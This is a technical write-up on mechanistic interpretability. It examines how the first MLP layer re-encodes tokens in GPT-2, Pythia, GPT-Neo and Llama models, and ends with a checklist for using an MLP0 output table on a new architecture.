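Gould and colleagues found a similar limit in a broader experiment. They trained two linear maps, one to extract an item's position in its sequence and the other to extract the kind of sequence. Combining the position of "February" with the kind of "first" should give "second". On held-out pairs, a decoder always recovered the intended token. In informal tests, the position map also gave 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week". But when the researchers passed the combined vectors through L12H0, it produced the correct next item for 90 per cent of held-out pairs and only 12.5 per cent of combinations that used Roman numerals. A decoder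 can therefore read a number from MLP0's output even when L12H0 does not produce the item that follows it. The mod-10 features also lack the head's bias towards later items, so L12H0 must use other numeric information in MLP0's output as well.

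## Whether the method carries over to other models

Most of the evidence for the effective embedding comes from GPT-2 small. That model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, adds a position vector to every token, and runs each attention layer before the MLP in the same block. Other models differ in at least one of these ways. The design of the block and the way a model handles position determine how accurate a table of MLP0's outputs can be. The tied matrices are the usual explanation for why GPT-2 re-encodes its tokens so early.

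### The tied-embedding explanation

When a model's embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the direct path from the embedding to the output, W_U W_E, has a large diagonal and is symmetric, because each entry is the dot product of two tokens' embeddings. Real text is not symmetric. For example, " York" often follows " New", but the reverse is rare. As McDougall and colleagues note, Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with tied embeddings and no layers cannot perfectly reproduce such word-pair statistics. Some layer therefore has to transform the token's embedding, and MLP0 is an obvious candidate.

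A two-token example shows that symmetry is not quite the problem. Let the embedding of " New" be (2, 0) and that of " York" be (4, 1). The direct path then adds these logits:

| Logit added to | After " New" | After " York" |
|---|---|---|
| " New" | 4 | 8 |
| " York" | 8 | 17 |

The two off-diagonal entries are equal, but the softmax compares only entries in the same column. After " New", " York" scores 4 higher than " New", which is odds of about 55 to 1, so the direct path gets this pair right. But after " York", " York" scores 9 higher than " New", so the direct path wrongly predicts " York York". A token can outscore a repeat of the current token only if its embedding is longer, so the first prediction worked only because " York" has a longer embedding than " New".

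That makes some ordinary phrases impossible. In "day by day", " by" should beat a second " day" after " day", and " day" should beat a second " by" after " by":

```
e_day · e_by  >  ‖e_day‖²
e_by · e_day  >  ‖e_by‖²
```

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives ‖e_day − e_by‖² < 0, which is impossible. Giving each output token its own bias does not help, because the biases cancel in the sum. So the main difficulty with tied embeddings is that the direct path favours repetition.

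The same difficulty arises when the statistics are symmetric. *Bigram 1* describes a toy model that learns a walk around a circle of points, where each step goes to a neighbouring point. The walk can go from point 0 to point 1 and from point 1 to point 0, so a tied direct path must again get at least one of these transitions wrong. The toy model has tied embeddings and one attention layer but no MLP. Its context is a single token, so the head attends entirely to that token and the OV matrix does the remapping. An attention layer can therefore fill the role that MLP0 has in the explanation.

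The explanation also doesn't establish that an early layer must counteract the prediction that the token will repeat. MLP0 writes the token in new directions but leaves W_E[t] in the residual stream, so the prediction remains. Some component has to counteract it, but a component in the last layer could do so. The deletion experiment suggests that MLP0 does little to counteract it in GPT-2 small.

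Tied models may re-encode tokens early to separate the current token from the predicted next token. In a tied model, the direction for " love" can mean either that the current token is " love" or that the model predicts " love" next. A head that reads this direction in a middle layer cannot tell the two apart. L10H7 depends on the difference, because it compares predictions at one position with tokens at another. If MLP0 writes the current token's identity in separate directions, later heads can read both. This would explain replacement more directly than the argument about word pairs does, but nobody seems to have tested it.

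### What separate matrices should change

In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, W_U W_E does not have to be symmetric or have a large diagonal. The direct path can learn that " York" follows " New" without also predicting " York York", and a token's input direction need not also act as a prediction. Later heads would then gain less from using MLP0's output instead of W_E. If they still relied more on MLP0's output, another cause would be more likely, such as the need for a higher-capacity embedding, which Gurnee and colleagues suggested.

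The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with tied embedding and unembedding matrices and once with separate ones, and then delete W_E from the inputs of the later layers in both. No such comparison appears to have been published, and the available evidence comes from models that differ in several ways. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which have separate matrices, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. Pythia was also trained without dropout and has a different block design, so the difference can't be attributed to the matrices alone.

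Other results suggest that MLP0 encodes tokens usefully both in models that tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, like GPT-2, and in models that don't, like Pythia. Gould and colleagues found mod-10 features in Pythia-1.4B, and also found them in Pythia-2.8B and a retrained GPT-2 Medium without adjusting their autoencoder's settings for either model. Tying therefore can't be the only reason a first MLP represents a number's last digit in a form that a later head can use.

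The tuned-lens experiment is weak evidence that MLP0 turns tokens into next-token predictions in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. The lens produced common continuations after MLP0 in both models, but it includes a trained transformation, and the best prediction from the current token alone is a word that often follows it. The lens could therefore produce " time" from any vector that identifies " first", whether or not MLP0 had stored the pair.

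*Bigram Subnetworks* provides more direct evidence about word pairs. The researchers searched fully trained models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. These subnetworks were concentrated in the first MLP layer, and they were critical to the full model's performance even when they contained less than 0.2 per cent of its parameters. This supports the idea that the first MLP does a lot of token-specific processing in more than one model. It does not show that later heads read the token's identity from that layer, because a first MLP that stored only word pairs, like the hypothetical one that writes " Obama" after " Barack", could produce the same result.

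### Parallel and serial blocks

GPT-2 has serial blocks, in which the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it. In a parallel block, both layers read the same vector and the model adds their outputs together:

```
serial:     x'  = x + Attn(LN(x))
            x'' = x' + MLP(LN(x'))

parallel:   x'' = x + Attn(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(x))
```

*CodeFuse-13B* (2023), a report on a language model for code, contrasts GPT-3's serial blocks with the parallel blocks that its own model takes from GPT-J. Developers choose the parallel design mainly for speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites a 15 per cent increase in training throughput in an earlier codebase, with similar losses early in training. Google's PaLM also uses parallel blocks, according to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022).

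With a parallel block, MLP0's output depends only on the token if the model does not add position vectors to its embeddings. GPT-J, Pythia and PaLM use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position. The residual stream entering the first block therefore contains only W_E[t]. MLP0 in a parallel block then receives only LN(W_E[t]), so each row of MLP0(W_E) matches MLP0's output for that token in every context.

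*Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) uses this fact to make models slightly faster. It precomputes the sum of the embedding and the first MLP's output for each vocabulary token, along with the first attention layer's queries, keys and values, so that the model can look them up instead of calculating them. For Pythia-6.9B, this means storing 16,384 numbers per token. When the model processes one token at a time, it reads these numbers instead of about 185 million weights. The saving is at most about 3 per cent because only one of the 32 layers benefits. Of the 16,384 numbers, 4,096 are the token's row of the table MLP0(W_E) + W_E, which is the part useful to an interpretability researcher.

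In serial models with rotary positions, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, Graef's method can precompute the first layer's queries, keys and values, but not its MLP, because the MLP's input depends on the output of attention. In a model like GPT-2, the method can't precompute the queries, keys and values either, because position vectors are added to the token embeddings before the first layer.

| Models | What MLP0 reads | Is MLP0(W_E) exact? |
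|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token, position and attention 0's output | No |
| Llama 2, Mistral | Token and attention 0's output | No |
| Pythia, GPT-J, PaLM | Token only | Yes |

Because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, MLP0's output depends only on the current token. Later layers may still not use that output in place of the token embedding. At layer 1, the residual stream contains W_E[t], attention 0's output and MLP0's output, and a head could read any of them. The parallel design also means that MLP1 is the first MLP that can combine the fragments of a split word, since MLP0 writes the same vector for the last fragment whatever the first fragment was. A table of MLP0's output for each token is therefore accurate for MLP0, but a head in layer 10 may respond to a whole word that the layers in between assembled.

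In Llama-style models, the table needs no correction for a missing position vector, but it still omits attention 0. The omission may matter, since Kaplan and colleagues found that in Llama2-7B the last fragment of a word attends strongly to the earlier ones in the first two or three layers. Kim, Na and colleagues report in *First Attentions Last* that transformers can bypass the connections from attention layers to MLPs, but they treat the first layer's attention output as an exception, so their result is not a good reason to assume that MLP0 can do without attention 0.

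### GPT-Neo's constant offset

GPT-Neo has tied embeddings like GPT-2, but its direct path behaves differently. In GPT-2, applying the logit lens to a token's raw embedding gives that token as the top result. A participant in the online discussion with Nanda found that GPT-Neo instead gives the same top token for every input. This happens because all of GPT-Neo's embeddings contain a large constant vector.

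If c is the constant and d_t is the part specific to token t, the logit for output token s after input token t is

```
e_t · e_s = (‖c‖² + c · d_t) + c · d_s + d_t · d_s
```

The terms in brackets are the same for every output token, so they don't affect the softmax. The term c · d_s is the same for every input token. When c is long enough, this term outweighs d_t · d_s, and the same output token gets the highest probability for every input token.

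Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (11, 1) and (10, 3), and each logit is the dot product of two embeddings. After the first token, the logits are 122 for the first token and 113 for the second. After the second token, they are 113 and 109, so the first token has the higher logit both times. Subtracting the average embedding, (10.5, 2), leaves (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1). Each token now has a dot product of 1.25 with itself and −1.25 with the other, so each predicts itself. GPT-Neo's embeddings also looked normal after Nanda subtracted their mean.

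An analyst should subtract the mean token embedding before comparing embeddings by cosine similarity, but not before computing MLP0(W_E). When the model runs, MLP0's input includes the mean embedding, which affects how much LayerNorm scales the token's own part. If the mean embedding has length 10 and the token's own part is perpendicular to it with length 3, the total length is 10.4, so the token's part has 29 per cent of the total length after normalisation. Subtracting the mean embedding first would raise this to 100 per cent, making the token's part about three and a half times too large when it reaches MLP0. LayerNorm's own centring does not remove the mean embedding, because it subtracts the mean of one vector's coordinates, not the mean vector across the vocabulary.

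### Reading heads in larger models

There is less evidence about MLP0 in the larger GPT-2 models, because Lad and colleagues' layer deletions also removed attention 0. McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, using W_U for the queries and the effective embedding for the keys. The two heads that stood out most in this test, which uses only the model's weights, were also among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in indirect object identification.

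The broadest use of an MLP0 table is in a method called MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied to six models. They normalised the embeddings and passed them through the first MLP in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B, Pythia 12B and Llama-3.1 8B. For heads in layer 0 they used the plain embeddings. They then scored each head on 20 relations, such as country to capital and adjective to comparative. The score for a relation R is

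```
score = (number of pairs (s, t) in R where t is in the head's top k outputs for s)
        / (number of pairs in R)
```

For most relations, k was 10, or 25 for the Llama-3.1 models because of their larger vocabulary. A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15 per cent. Because this threshold is low, Elhelo and Geva also scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of these matrices reached the threshold, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads, and no random matrix reached it in the other five models.

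The scores also correlated with what the heads did on real prompts. Elhelo and Geva gave the models sentences such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head promoted "London" at the last word. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between the scores from the weights and those from the prompts was 0.93 for capitals when the head could attend only to the last word, and 0.89 when it could attend freely. For copying, it fell from 0.89 to 0.60, so a head that copies a word it attends to fully may do something else when it can attend freely. Removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 per cent.

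Scores from single-token words also carried over to words that the tokenizer splits. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was at most 0.05 below the single-token figure. The middle layers probably assemble the split word into a vector that the head processes much like a single-token word. The result doesn't mean that the row for the word's last fragment is accurate.

These results show that an MLP0 table works in several architectures, but not that it works better than W_E. Elhelo and Geva mention only one comparison between the two. For Llama-3.1 70B, they used W_E without the first MLP because the results were better, but they give no figures.

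The scores of the best heads raise the possibility that the first MLP is also a poor fit for the smaller Llama model:

| Model | Table | Highest score for country to capital |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | With first MLP | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | With first MLP | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Without first MLP | 0.87 |

The table is exact in Pythia but omits layer-0 attention in Llama, which could explain the 8B model's low score. But the models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data, and the larger Llama may have more specialised heads. Scoring Llama-3.1 8B with both tables would take little compute and would help to decide between these explanations. An MLP0 table can still be useful in serial models, since Gould and colleagues used one to find successor heads in Llama-2.

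### Checks before using the table on a new model

The checks below start with the ones that take the least work.

1. Read the model's code to see whether its blocks are serial or parallel and whether it adds position vectors to the embeddings. If the table should be exact, run the same token in two different sentences. MLP0's outputs should match up to rounding error.

2. Adapt the calculation to the model's own normalisation and MLP. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, has separate LayerNorms for attention and the MLP because of an oversight in the code, and the table has to use the MLP's. Llama-style models do not subtract the mean when they normalise, so centring the embeddings in advance would change the result. Their MLPs also multiply two projections of the input together, so the formula for GPT-2 does not apply. Comparing a few rows with the model's own MLP0 output, with attention 0 switched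 off, will catch most mistakes.

3. Find out whether W_U is the transpose of W_E, and look at the diagonal of W_U W_E before and after subtracting the average embedding. A strong diagonal that appears only afterwards points to an offset like GPT-Neo's.

4. In a serial model, measure how much of the variance in MLP0's output the token explains. In a parallel model with rotary positions, the answer is 100 per cent by design, so this test reveals nothing.

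5. Test replacement by knocking out each MLP in turn and then, separately, removing W_E from the inputs of the later layers. Keep the direct path to the output intact, especially if the model has separate matrices. The direct path may then hold useful word pairs, and deleting it could raise the loss even if no head reads W_E.

6. Choose a head with a known function, such as one that attends to duplicate tokens, and score it with W_E, MLP0(W_E) and their sum. Score some random matrices as well. If W_E gives the clearest result, as it apparently did for Llama-3.1 70B, the first MLP should not be in the table by default.

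7. Compare the table's results for the heads of interest with their outputs on real prompts, including prompts with split words. If the two disagree, use the residual stream just before the head.
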